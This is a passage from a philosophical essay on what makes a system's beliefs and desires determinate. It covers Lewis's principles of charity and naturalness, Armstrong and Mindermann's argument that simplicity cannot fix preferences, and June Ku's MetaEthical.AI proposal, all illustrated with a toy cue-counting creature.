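A drawback of this view is that Karl's beliefs depend partly on what happens in other people. Lewis acknowledged that this seems wrong, but it also seems wrong to deny that a mental state can occasionally fail to play its usual role. He regarded his view as a compromise between these two intuitions. The view can also leave Karl's attitudes indeterminate, since he belongs to broader and narrower kinds, and the best scheme for one may not be the best for another.

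### Excluding gerrymandered contents

Lewis's first statement of charity leaves open which basic values are reasonable. Suppose the counter's credence that a certain distant star has an even number of planets stays at 0.5 whatever cues arrive. Finding food has a utility of 2 if the number is even and 0 if it is odd, while a failed dig has a utility of −6 either way. The average utility of finding food is still 1, so digging left at a count of 2 is still worth 10/17. On this interpretation, the counter wants food only on condition that the star has an even number of planets. The interpretation fits everything the counter does, because no cue bears on the star.

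In *New Work*, Lewis argued that charity should exclude contents that involve very unnatural properties. For him, a natural property marks a real similarity between things, and naturalness comes in degrees. His example of an excluded content was the desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life lasting an even number of weeks. He also held that we should interpret people as expecting emeralds to be green rather than "grue", even if their behaviour so far fits both. "Grue" is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial colour term, which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise.

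Lewis applied the same reasoning to a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. "Quaddition" gives the same results as addition for small numbers, but gives 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds some bound. The puzzle is what makes it true that a person doing arithmetic intends to add rather than quadd. Lewis answered that adding is the default interpretation because addition is the more natural operation. Someone can intend to quadd, but she must do or think something that makes the ordinary interpretation fit badly, such as deciding to quadd from now on to tease philosophers.

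Lewis took this preference for natural contents to be part of what it is for a state to have a content, not an empirical claim about what people tend to think, so it requires an objective difference between more and less natural properties. Chalmers declined to rely on a similar distinction between physical states in his reply to Putnam, and anyone who shares his doubts will have trouble with Lewis's solution too. Natural properties were also a late addition and, according to *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, the big exception to the rule that Lewis's main ideas were present in outline from his earliest work. Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, considers them inessential to Lewis's theory of interpretation, since Lewis had other limits on content. For example, he held that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, and that some hypotheses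 are more credible than others before any evidence comes in.

### Truth, intelligibility and prediction

Lewis developed his version of charity in response to Davidson, who wanted an interpretation that makes Karl consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" by our own standards. In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a principle of humanity instead. As Byrne reports in *Interpretivism*, Simon Blackburn distinguishes the two by saying that charity maximises truth and humanity maximises intelligibility.

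The two principles give different interpretations if we again move the counter to a place where cues are right only 60% of the time. If we maximise true beliefs, the creature's beliefs would change although nothing inside it had, which is also the drawback of deriving its model from its environment. Its desires would have to change too, because it still digs at a count of 2 and leaves at a count of 1. The disutility of a failed dig would now lie between 1.5 and 2.25. Under a principle of humanity, we can say that the creature has carried over an understandable mistake from its old home. By the time of *New Work*, Lewis was using "humanity" and "sophisticated charity" for the same thing.

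Davidson and Lewis also gave these principles different roles. Byrne attributes to Davidson and Dennett the view that an ideally placed interpreter's judgements about what someone believes are guaranteed to be correct. Byrne points out that the interpreter has beliefs too, so this view presupposes facts about mental content without explaining what they consist in. Lewis used the interpreter only as a dramatic device, so he could drop the interpreter and keep the principles.

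For Dennett, the best interpretation is the one that predicts best. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he connected this with compression. A pattern in data is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing it piece by piece. This test excludes attributions that predict badly or have to specify every response separately. However, it can't separate attributions that predict equally well, and even the reversed attribution of the counter predicts every dig. Dennett's instructions for using the intentional stance would exclude the reversed attribution, since we are to begin with what the creature *ought* to believe and want. But the choice then depends on a judgement about what is reasonable, as it does for Lewis.

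Robert Williams builds more into that judgement in *The Metaphysics of Representation*. A thin, structural conception of rationality requires only that an agent's beliefs, desires and actions fit together, but Williams adds substantive demands on what the agent believes and wants. Buchanan and Dogramaci, in *Representation and Rationality*, note that he includes certain moral demands but leaves it to specialists in ethics and related fields to decide whether a basic desire for a saucer of mud is irrational. Adding demands lets us exclude more attributions, but it would also make facts about what Karl wants depend on facts about what he ought to want, which are at least as hard to identify in physical terms.

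### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's comparison between a mechanical and an intentional description into a calculation. They define a *device* by its rule for turning inputs into outputs, and an *agent* by the goal it pursues. They start with a probability of 1/2 for each, so that by Bayes' rule

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

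Each term on the right is an average over many possible agents or many possible devices. A description scores well if it makes the observed behaviour likely. A family of descriptions that could fit almost any behaviour spreads its probability across many sequences of actions, so it scores poorly on any one of them.

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were to reach one of the balloons. At each step an agent takes one of the best moves towards its goal with some fixed probability, and otherwise takes a worse one. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different deterministic rules. The experimenters chose the triangle's path and then compared the two scores, which convert to the following odds:

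| Path | Better description | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

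The roundabout path to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule explains the path even less well than the agent description does. Another path headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. The agent description fitted this path worse than the device description did until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally.

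A thermostat is a borderline case of an agent, since "start heating if it's too cold" is about as short as "keep the room near the set temperature". The counter seems similar, because its rule about 2 and −2 is very short. But a reactive system can be a clear case. One of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo plays well without searching ahead, and "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

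The result depends on which devices and agents we allow and how likely we think each one is to begin with. Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling the probability subjective. They also point out a problem with allowing every possible program as a device and favouring shorter ones. Such a program can consist of a general planner and a goal, so the device description need never be longer than the agent description by more than the length of the planner. To address this, they suggest penalising programs for computing time.

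A more basic limit for our purposes is that the method compares goals while holding beliefs fixed, since the agents in the grid know where everything is. If we let beliefs vary too, our two readings of the counter predict the same actions, so observing those actions doesn't change the odds set by our prior probabilities. A prior that favours simpler attributions might favour one reading, but there are separate reasons to think that simplicity is not enough.

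### Can we rationalise any behaviour?

One objection to Lewis is that his principles rule out too few interpretations. Williams imagines someone who is always certain that she can do only one thing, which is whatever she then does. Since she has only one option, it is always her best option. We could interpret anyone in this way, so the rationalisation principle on its own is trivial.

Elliott replies that we should never apply the principle on its own. Ordinary experience gives people plenty of evidence that they could have acted otherwise, so someone who started with reasonable beliefs and updated them sensibly would not end up certain, at every moment, that she had no alternative. Elliott adds that Williams can't easily give this reply, because on his theory we have to settle what Karl's options are before we ask what Karl believes.

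More generally, Elliott argues that critics have divided Lewis's theory in the wrong place. They separate how well Karl's beliefs match his evidence from how well his attitudes explain his behaviour, and treat the correct interpretation as a compromise between the two. Neither standard covers what Karl would have done if his evidence had been different. But if Karl is afraid of clowns, part of his fear is that he would run from one, even if he never meets one.

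Elliott divides the theory into principles of *fit* and principles of *humanity*. Fit concerns the whole causal role of Karl's inner states. If a state carries certain credences and utilities, then each possible piece of evidence should lead to a state that carries the updated credences, and each of those states should cause the behaviour that its credences and utilities support. How we interpret one state therefore limits how we can interpret the others. Principles of humanity constrain the contents of the states and are mainly used to break ties. On Elliott's reading, Lewis was a realist about inner states. Lewis later described his 1974 paper as too behaviouristic, since it seemed to assign attitudes to Karl directly from his evidence and actions.

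This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but many interpretations still fit equally well. Both readings of the counter fit at every count and for every cue, so in Elliott's defence the choice between them depends on the principle of humanity.

### One rational response or several?

Buchanan and Dogramaci argue against the proposal that Karl's attitudes are whichever ones make him most rational, given his evidence and his dispositions to act. They think it fails whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one set of beliefs (*uniqueness*) or sometimes permits several (*permissivism*), a question on which philosophers disagree.

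Suppose first that permissivism is true. Karl has found a couple of green emeralds in a quarry, and his evidence permits him either to be confident that the next one will be green or to be more cautious. A bold Karl and a cautious Karl with this same evidence might both look for the next emerald, the bold one because he loves green emeralds and the cautious one partly because he loves blue ones and thinks the next might be blue. According to Buchanan and Dogramaci, the two could share all their dispositions to act, and perhaps all their desires, and still differ in their beliefs.

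It's doubtful that the two Karls could share both their behaviour and their dispositions. Suppose the bold Karl has credence 0.9 that the emerald is green and 0.1 that it is blue, while the cautious Karl has credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Each gives an emerald of either colour a utility of 1, and the walk to the quarry reduces utility by 0.2, so both set off. If they then see that a magpie has been there first, and they know that it takes every green stone and leaves the blue ones, going is worth 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 to the bold Karl and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to the cautious one. Only the cautious Karl would go, so their dispositions already differed when they both set off.

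We can remove the difference by changing the bold Karl's desires. If a green emerald is worth 2/3 to him and a blue one 4, the trip is worth the same to both men before and after the magpie's visit. This is the earlier trick of making utilities depend on the state of the world. It supports Buchanan and Dogramaci's second, more general argument that whichever permitted beliefs we attribute, we can find desires that make the same actions rational. To choose between the two Karls, we would need a standard for how much someone may reasonably value a blue emerald, and Buchanan and Dogramaci find it absurd to suppose there is one.

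Now suppose uniqueness is true. Karl's evidence then fixes the beliefs that would be rational for him, so we attribute those, along with whatever desires make his actions rational. Karl comes out perfectly rational, and so does everyone else, which can't be right.

One reply is that ordinary desires can't make every pattern of behavior rational. Suppose a creature like the counter has credences in "left" of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94 at counts of 0, 1 and 2, and that it digs left at 1 but leaves at 0 and 2. The advantage of digging left over leaving is a straight-line function of this credence, so it can't be positive at 0.8 and negative at both 0.5 and 0.94. No utilities for food, failure and leaving will make this creature perfectly rational, unless it is indifferent between all three. We would have to give it a basic desire to dig left after exactly one more left cue than right cues, whatever it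 finds there. Whether the argument works therefore depends on whether such desires are acceptable, just as the argument about the two Karls depends on what someone may reasonably want. Buchanan and Dogramaci think few desires, if any, are irrational in themselves, but Lewis's view requires that many are.

Elliott replies that Lewis never proposed to maximise rationality. The theory that defines belief and desire is a theory of ordinary people, and everyone knows that they reason imperfectly, so an interpretation that makes Karl flawless fits the theory badly. We can therefore say that the odd creature wants food and makes a mistake at a count of 2. This reply avoids the absurd conclusion of the second argument, but it doesn't help us choose between the bold and cautious Karls. It also leaves us without a clear standard for the best interpretation, since Lewis never specified how much irrationality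 to expect. Buchanan and Dogramaci instead treat the link between rationality and belief as contingent. They expect that Karl believes what he does because of some physical or functional facts, but that we can't work out which ones by reflecting on what would be rational for him.

### Choosing between the two readings

Naturalness doesn't help to choose between the counter's two readings, since a reliability of 0.9 is no more gerrymandered than one of 0.8. Predictive gain doesn't help either. Humanity doesn't rule out 0.9. A reasonable creature that had lived the counter's life would have noticed how often its digs succeeded and settled on 0.8, but nothing in the counter changes when a dig succeeds or fails. Any view it has about its cues must therefore be one it started with, and starting with 90% is intelligible, unlike craving mud.

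Charity in Davidson's sense chooses 0.8 because that is the true value. On its own, though, it would change a creature's attitudes whenever we moved the creature somewhere new. We can avoid this by combining it with Lewis's postscript and asking which scheme gives true beliefs to counters in general. If most counters live where cues are right 80% of the time, one that we move to a place with less reliable cues keeps its credences and becomes overconfident. This seems the best case for the first reading, though it depends on which actual and possible creatures we include in the kind.

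It still doesn't settle the utilities. With a reliability of 0.8, the disutility of a failed dig could be anything from 4 to 16 times the utility of finding food. We might narrow this range by assuming that the creature wants what is good for it, but charity about its beliefs can then conflict with charity about its desires. If a failed dig did 30 times as much harm as a meal does good, a creature with true beliefs and sensible desires would wait for a count of 3, where the odds are 64 to 1. The counter digs at 2, so either it trusts its cues too much or it cares too little about failure. Lewis accepted this sort of indeterminacy, where no interpretation satisfies every principle and several compromises are equally good.

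Lewis suggested that when the best schemes tie, we could attribute only the attitudes they agree on. At a count of 2, the counter would then believe that the food is probably on the left. It would also prefer finding food to leaving, and leaving to a failed dig. But there would be no fact about whether its credence was 0.94 or 0.99. Lewis also mentioned a more daring option, in which the counter has every attitude that any of the tied schemes assigns, and so has both credences at once.

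He was much less willing to accept a tie between interpretations that satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that two very different ones did, he wrote, that would only show that we had not yet found all the principles. This may be reasonable for people, whose lives contain many facts that could break a tie. But the counter has one cell and two thresholds, and a further principle may have nothing more to use.

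## Can an irrational system implement beliefs and utilities?

A system passes the strictest tests so far only if its attributed credences obey the laws of probability, change exactly as Bayes' rule requires, and always lead it to an option with the greatest expected utility. People don't reliably do any of this, so if only a perfectly coherent system can have credences, nobody has any. In an example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone has ten seconds to win £100 by naming the prime factors of 82,717. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simpler facts that she is confident of, so by the laws of probability she should be confident of the answer too, but she has no idea what it is.

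### Preferences that no credences fit

Some departures from the model are systematic. In Ellsberg's paradox, an urn holds 300 balls. Exactly 100 are red, and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball at random, and the bets pay as follows:

| Bet | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £1,000 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £0 | £1,000 |
| D | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |

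Many people prefer A to B and D to C. Let *r*, *g* and *b* be a person's credences in the three colours, and let £1,000 have utility 1 and £0 utility 0. A is worth *r* and B is worth *g*, so she prefers A only if *r* is greater than *g*. C is worth *r* + *b* and D is worth *g* + *b*, so she prefers D only if *g* is greater than *r*. No credences meet both conditions, and changing the utilities doesn't help as long as she prefers £1,000 to £0.

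Her preferences do follow a pattern, since A and D are the bets with known chances of winning (1/3 and 2/3). The textbook suggests that people may care about knowing the chances for its own sake. Winning £1,000 on a bet with known chances would then be a better outcome than winning it on C, and her preferences would maximise expected utility. This may be true of some people, but we can make any choices fit if we redescribe the outcomes whenever they don't. At some point we have to say that a person made a mistake, and then our attribution has to include an account of her mistakes.

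### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how much freedom this gives us. They split a policy into two parts. A *reward function* gives a number to each action in each situation, and does the work of utilities. A *planner* turns a reward function into a policy. It covers everything about how the agent gets from wanting to acting, including false beliefs, forgetfulness and biases. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* fit a policy π when

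*p*(*R*) = π.

They assume that we already know the whole policy, π, so further observation can't help. Any reward function will then fit, because we can pair it with a planner that turns it into π. For example, we could say that Karl wants above all to be ill but is extremely bad at getting what he wants.

Three artificial pairs are especially easy to construct. For the counter they are:

| Planner | Reward function |
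|---|---|
| Follows the counter's rule, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the rule prescribes, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the rule prescribes, 0 for anything else |

On the first pair, the creature wants nothing. On the second, it wants only to obey its rule and is perfectly rational. On the third, it hates obeying its rule, so it always acts against its own wishes.

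Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't exclude these pairs by preferring the simplest one, where a pair's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Given a program that outputs the simplest pair that fits π, we can add a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward function, which gives π, and another that turns π into any of the pairs in the table. Each of these pairs is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest. Reversing the signs also adds little complexity. If a planner and a reward function fit π, so does the opposite reward function with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward we give it. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who competently seeks pleasure from someone who seeks pain and always gets it wrong. Penalising programs for their running time leads to much the same result.

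The other half of the argument is that the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than these. It has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair also has to settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. When Slovic and Tversky studied the Allais paradox, another pattern of choice that conflicts with expected utility, people gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this half of the argument as a conjecture.

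### Is the reasonable pair really more complex?

Showing that the reasonable pair is complicated isn't enough, because human behaviour is complicated too. If a brain produces behaviour by applying something like a planner to something like a reward function, the shortest program for that behaviour might have to do the same. The artificial pairs would then contain the reasonable pair plus a little extra code, so the reasonable pair would be the simplest. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, even 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. Physicists could likewise replace any law with a list of everything that happens, but few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

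Later versions of the argument are based on information. According to *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, human biases and preferences together contain more information than human behaviour does, so we need extra assumptions to infer preferences from behaviour. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) expresses this as *H*(*R*, *p*) > *H*(π), where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The inequality holds whenever we can't tell which of several pairs produced a policy. But it doesn't show that the reasonable pair is longer than its rivals, because the artificial pairs also add something to the policy.

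Armstrong and Mindermann seem to be right about the counter. The program "Add 1 for left, subtract 1 for right, dig at 2 or −2" is shorter than any natural program that also includes credences and the utilities 1, 0 and −6. Nobody knows the shortest program for a brain, and it may not divide into a planner and a reward function. The reversal of signs remains a problem in both cases, because a program that minimises losses needn't be longer than one that maximises gains.

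We can't use predictive success to choose between the pairs either. *preferences as an instinctive stance* therefore contrasts Dennett's stance with a "preference stance", which we adopt to find out what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone wants and where she has gone wrong. They infer that people share *normative assumptions*, such as charity, about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

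### What mistakes and mechanisms can reveal

*Human irrationality* (2021) argues that the way people are irrational carries extra information about what they want, provided that we model it correctly. Suppose a noisy counter chooses each option with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of the option's expected utility, an assumption known as *Boltzmann rationality*. At a count of 1, our first reading (cues 80% reliable, a utility of −6 for a failed dig) gives digging left an expected utility of −0.4, so the creature would dig left about 40% of the time. The second reading (90% and −30) gives −2.1, so the creature would dig left only about 11% of the time. The noisy creature's mistakes would therefore distinguish the two readings, even though a perfect creature would make the same choices under both.

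The answer depends on how we model the system's errors. Wrongly assuming that someone is rational can leave us worse off than ignoring her behaviour, according to *Human irrationality*. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers learning agents about which we know only that their average shortfall from the best policy vanishes over time. In general, we can recover only such an agent's preferred action in each state. Assuming Boltzmann rationality lets us recover more, but it's an odd model of a limited mind, because the agent would have to estimate the value of each action perfectly. Noise also can't rule out the reversed attribution, because that attribution gives every option the same expected utility as our usual reading.

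We can also look at the algorithm inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings and tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. He has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call. The algorithms differ, because one estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. Armstrong and Mindermann add that we can infer her desires from the algorithm only if its variables mean what their names suggest.

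Interventions can give us evidence that the policy alone can't. A planner specifies what the agent would do with a *different* reward function, so if some part of a brain carries the reward, we can change that part and see whether the choices change accordingly. If they do, we can reject the planner that ignores rewards. But we can't reject the sign-reversed planner this way, because it predicts the same results if we read every state of that part as carrying the opposite reward.

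### Measuring incoherence

Even if we can identify the right parts, a real brain won't obey the model exactly, so we need to say how much error to allow. Julia Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) treats coherence as a matter of degree. We can measure how incoherent a person is by the distance from their credences to the nearest credences that obey the laws of probability.

Suppose someone facing Ellsberg's urn gives red a credence of 1/3 and green and blue 1/4 each, which add up to 5/6 instead of 1. If we measure her distance from coherence by adding up the changes needed, it is 1/6, and there are many nearest coherent credences. We could raise red to 1/2, raise green to 5/12, or raise green and blue to 1/3 each. If we add up the squares of the changes instead, there is only one nearest set, with about 0.39 for red and 0.31 for each of the others. So even when the distance is small, we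 may not know which coherent credences she is close to.

It may be better to leave her credences incoherent. If we attribute 1/3 for each colour, the bets in each pair tie, so she loses no expected utility by choosing A and D, but we can't explain why she *prefers* them. The original numbers explain her preference for A over B, and if she also gives "green or blue" its known chance of 2/3, they can help explain her preference for D.

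Staffel takes credences as given and measures how far they fall short of being rational. To use her approach to decide whether a system has credences at all, we would also have to measure how far the system departs from Bayesian updating and from the best choices. We would then have to weigh these departures against one another, and different weights could favour different attributions.

### The best a limited system can do

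Perfect coherence takes a lot of resources. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calculates that without simplifying assumptions, a system with credences in just 50 logically independent propositions would have to store more than a quadrillion numbers. We could instead ask whether a system does as well as possible within its limits, a standard called *bounded optimality*, rather than how far it is from perfect.

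One example is the absent-minded driver, who wants the second exit but can't remember whether he has passed the first. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* gives a version in which the motorway has endless identical exits and the driver has no memory, so he must have the same probability *c* of continuing at every exit. He succeeds only if he continues once and then turns, which has probability *c*(1 − *c*). This is highest when *c* is 1/2, which gives him a 1 in 4 chance. He would be certain to fail if he always turned, because he would leave at the first exit, or if he never turned. His best policy is therefore to toss a coin at each exit, though this would be foolish for a driver with a memory.

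The driver's goal and beliefs explain his policy as a whole, but we can't update them step by step. If we update his beliefs after he passes the first exit, they imply that the next exit is the right one, so he should certainly turn. He tosses a coin anyway, because his internal state hasn't changed. If we accept bounded optimality as our standard, we therefore have to give up the requirement that credences always update consistently.

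The standard also depends on what we count as a limit. If we count every feature of a brain as a limit, the only policy available to it is the one it has, which is then the best available policy for any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that many biases might be good uses of limited computing power in our ancestors' environments. But they think this would be extremely hard to work out in practice, and that this approach wrongly assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

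### Beliefs in fragments

Some failures of coherence may come from treating several sets of beliefs as one. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalled that he used to hold inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street and the nearby railway. He thought that the street ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He explained that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which came into action in different situations. One fragment included the direction of the street and another the direction of the railway. Both included the belief that the street and railway were parallel, but no fragment included all three.

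Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo develop this idea by specifying what information is available to a person for each purpose. Someone who can't find the factors of 82,717 may easily confirm, with a pencil, that 181 × 457 = 82,717. The question of whether she "has" the information has no good answer unless we specify the purpose.

A creature could be fragmented in a way we can check. Suppose one cell controls digging, and a second cell responds to smells and controls which way the creature walks. The first might carry a credence of 0.94 in "left" while the second carries 0.2. Any single credence would mispredict either the digging or the walking. If altering one cell changes one activity without changing the other, we have a physical reason to attribute two sets of credences. Without some such reason, we could make anyone coherent by assigning a new fragment to every choice. For example, giving Ellsberg's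 bettor one fragment for the choice between A and B and another for the choice between C and D seems only to restate the puzzle if she makes both choices while looking at the same list of bets.

### The capped counter

Fragmentation can't help with a counter that has only one cell and whose count can't go beyond 2 in either direction. After the cues left, left, left, right, an ordinary counter is at 2 and digs. The capped one stays at 2 on the third left cue, drops to 1 on the right cue, and leaves. Among sequences of four cues, the two act differently only after this one and its mirror image, which together occur about 11% of the time. With our usual utilities, if the bell always rings after four cues, the average utility is 0.66 for the ordinary counter and 0.59 for the capped one.

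We could say that the capped creature's credences are sometimes wrong. On this view, it still has credence 0.8 at a count of 1 and 0.94 at a count of 2, but it fails to update when a left cue arrives at 2. This explains all its digging. The error is slight after left, left, left, right, when its credence is 0.8 and should be 0.94. But after ten left cues followed by two right ones, the odds on "left" are 65,536 to 1, while the creature's count is 0 and its credence is 0.5.

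We could also assign the creature different credences. It can't update exactly on fallible cues unless it was certain from the start. If it takes its cues to be infallible, it is equally certain of "left" at 1 and at 2, so we can't explain why it leaves at 1 and digs at 2 unless it is indifferent between the two. Suppose instead that its credences are about prey moving among five burrows, and that digging left reaches only the leftmost burrow and digging right only the rightmost. The creature then updates perfectly and always makes the best choice. If we insist on exact rationality, we should therefore interpret its beliefs as being about moving prey rather than buried food, even if it has never lived among burrows.

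Bounded optimality gives another answer. After a long wait, each count is four times as common as the one below it if the food is on the left, and a quarter as common if the food is on the right. Each step up therefore multiplies the odds on "left" by 16 instead of 4, so a count of 1 means odds of 16 to 1 and a count of 2 means 256 to 1. With a utility of −6 for a failed dig, the creature would do better to dig at 1. Its thresholds make the best use of its cell only if a failed dig is between 16 and 256 times as bad as finding food is good, compared with 4 to 16 times on the usual reading. Like the driver's beliefs, these credences don't update consistently, since one left cue should raise even odds only to 4 to 1.

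The better reading depends on when the bell usually rings. If it rings after one or two cues, the cap makes no difference, and credences of 0.8 and 0.94 are correct. If it usually rings much later, a creature with those credences is badly underconfident, and we have some reason to attribute the higher credences and a stronger aversion to failure instead.

The remaining option is to say that the capped creature has no credences. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because every physical cell has some limit. A counter capped at 10 also fails the exact test, but once it has reached 10, it would need nine more right cues than left ones before the cap could make it leave when the ordinary counter would dig. If that creature has credences, some failures of updating must be tolerable, and a definition that allows for them must account for how often they happen and how much they change the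 creature's behavior.

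## How does one complete proposal map a brain to a decision algorithm?

We can allow for some irrationality by treating coherence as one merit among several and choosing the attribution that does best overall. June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduced one such proposal, MetaEthical.AI. Ku wanted to define the goal that an ethical AI system should pursue, precisely enough for a computer to work with. She bases that goal on people's own values, so she first has to specify when a brain has those values.

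In the first stage of her account, she selects a *decision algorithm* for the brain, an abstract computation whose states include credences and utilities and whose outputs are decisions. In the second stage, she specifies what those states are about, which the first stage leaves open.

Ku assumes that computing power has no limit and that we already have a complete, fine-grained causal model of the world, including adult human brains. She calls the resulting proposal "AIXI for Friendliness", after a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. Ku imagines an oracle supplying the causal model, though she thinks detailed simulations of whole brains would probably be enough. These assumptions put her in much the same position as Lewis's interpreter.

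Ku wrote the definition as code in setlX, a programming language that works directly with sets. One reader suspected that some of the functions in the code stood for tasks nobody knows how to perform, such as mapping each brain to its rational self's values. Ku invited readers to point to a specific function. She said she had often run into philosophical gaps early on but was finding mostly minor bugs by the end. About 42% of the procedures had automated tests, generally the easier ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

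This is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness. But the tests can show only that the code does what Ku intended, not whether the algorithm it selects is the one the brain has. Ku returned to the intuitions behind her principles in a 2021 talk, where she took questions from Stuart Armstrong. He and Mindermann had argued that simplicity can't identify a person's preferences.

### Matching brain states to decision states

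*New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, which Ku posted later in 2019, lists the steps. She starts with the brain as a *causal Markov model*, in which the next state depends only on the present state and any input. This model generates a causal model of the kind that the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined, so it also covers what would happen under interventions. For the counter, the model would include the voltage change that each cue causes and the cut-offs for digging, which are 215 millivolts or more for left and 185 or less for right.

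A candidate must then have the mathematical form of a decision algorithm, which is a list with a fixed place for each component. Ku doesn't name the components in her summary, but her other remarks make clear that they include credences and preferences.

There must also be an implementation function from brain states to decision states, such that two routes from a brain state to a decision event always lead to the same result. Ku draws on Chalmers's account of implementation, so we can take these to be the routes we used for counting. Suppose the cell is at 211 millivolts when a left cue arrives, and then the bell rings. If we follow the physics first, the cell goes to 221 millivolts and the creature digs left, which we map to the decision to dig left. If we map first, we get a credence of 0.8, which the algorithm updates to 0.94. It then compares an expected utility of 0.59 for digging with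 0 for leaving, and outputs the decision to dig left.

Under this requirement, the brain must strictly match the algorithm, but the algorithm can be a bad one. The capped counter, whose count never goes beyond 2, perfectly implements an algorithm in which a left cue doesn't change a credence of 0.94. This failure to update counts against the algorithm only when we score its coherence. A system can therefore have credences even if it updates them badly, which the exact test of Bayesian updating didn't allow.

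Random slips are harder to map. Suppose the cell sometimes misses a left cue because one of its channels sticks. A complete causal model includes the stuck channel. But if we map the cell to a credence of 0.8 whether or not the channel is stuck, the same credence and cue will lead to different outcomes, and the two routes will sometimes give different results. We have to map the two conditions to different decision states, such as "attending" and "not attending", or add random errors to the algorithm. A brain can slip in many ways, and either change makes the algorithm longer.

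The procedure also depends on the causal model we start from. One reader pointed out that Ku's method for combining people's utilities gives different results depending on which outcomes we treat as the same. Ku replied that her initial version takes the ontology (the things and distinctions in the model) as given, perhaps from an oracle or from a world model that the AI system has inferred.

This reply is good enough if the worry is only that nobody has such a model, because we want to know what settles a brain's credences, not how to discover them. But choosing the distinctions takes more than gathering facts. If we draw the brain's boundary around the part of the counter that compares the voltage with the thresholds, the voltage becomes an outside input. That part has no memory, so it has no credences to update. The physical facts are the same wherever we draw the boundary, so Ku needs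 some reason to draw it in one place rather than another.

### Scoring the candidates

Many algorithms could meet these requirements, so Ku selects the one that best satisfies four further criteria:

- *Compression.* The algorithm should greatly shorten the description of how the brain's states lead to one another.
- *Probabilistic coherence.* Its credences should obey the laws of probability, and they should also fit the causal models that it represents.
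- *Instrumental rationality.* It should choose what best serves its utilities.
- *Ambition.* It should explain as much as possible.

The summary doesn't include a rule for weighing the criteria. We can still informally compare two candidates when one does at least as well as the other on every criterion. The table lists six candidates for the counter, all of which produce the right digging.

| Candidate | Coherent? | Instrumentally rational? | Compression and ambition |
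|---|---|---|---|
| Cues 80% reliable, failed dig −6 | Yes | Yes | Explains every dig |
| Cues 90% reliable, failed dig −30 | Yes | Yes | Explains every dig, at about the same length |
| Cues 80% reliable, failed dig −30 | Yes | No, since it digs at a count of 2, where digging is worth −0.82 | Needs an extra rule for its bad choices |
| Finding food −1, failed dig 6, always takes the worst option | Yes | No | About as short as the first |
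| Indifferent to everything | Yes | Yes, because all its options tie | Its utilities explain no digs |
| Certain where some moving prey is | Yes | Yes | Explains every dig and is probably shorter |

Requiring instrumental rationality rules out interpreting the brain as a creature that always acts against its own wishes. Simplicity alone couldn't rule that out. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this requirement a normative assumption, and Ku makes it openly, describing her method as maximising charity. Ambition counts against interpreting the brain as an indifferent creature.

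Coherence doesn't separate the first two readings, even though Ku extends it to causal models. At a count of 1, a creature that treats its cues as 80% reliable should have credence 0.68 that the next cue will point left, or 0.82 if it treats them as 90% reliable. Each credence fits the causal model it is based on, and nothing in the cell corresponds to an expectation about the next cue.

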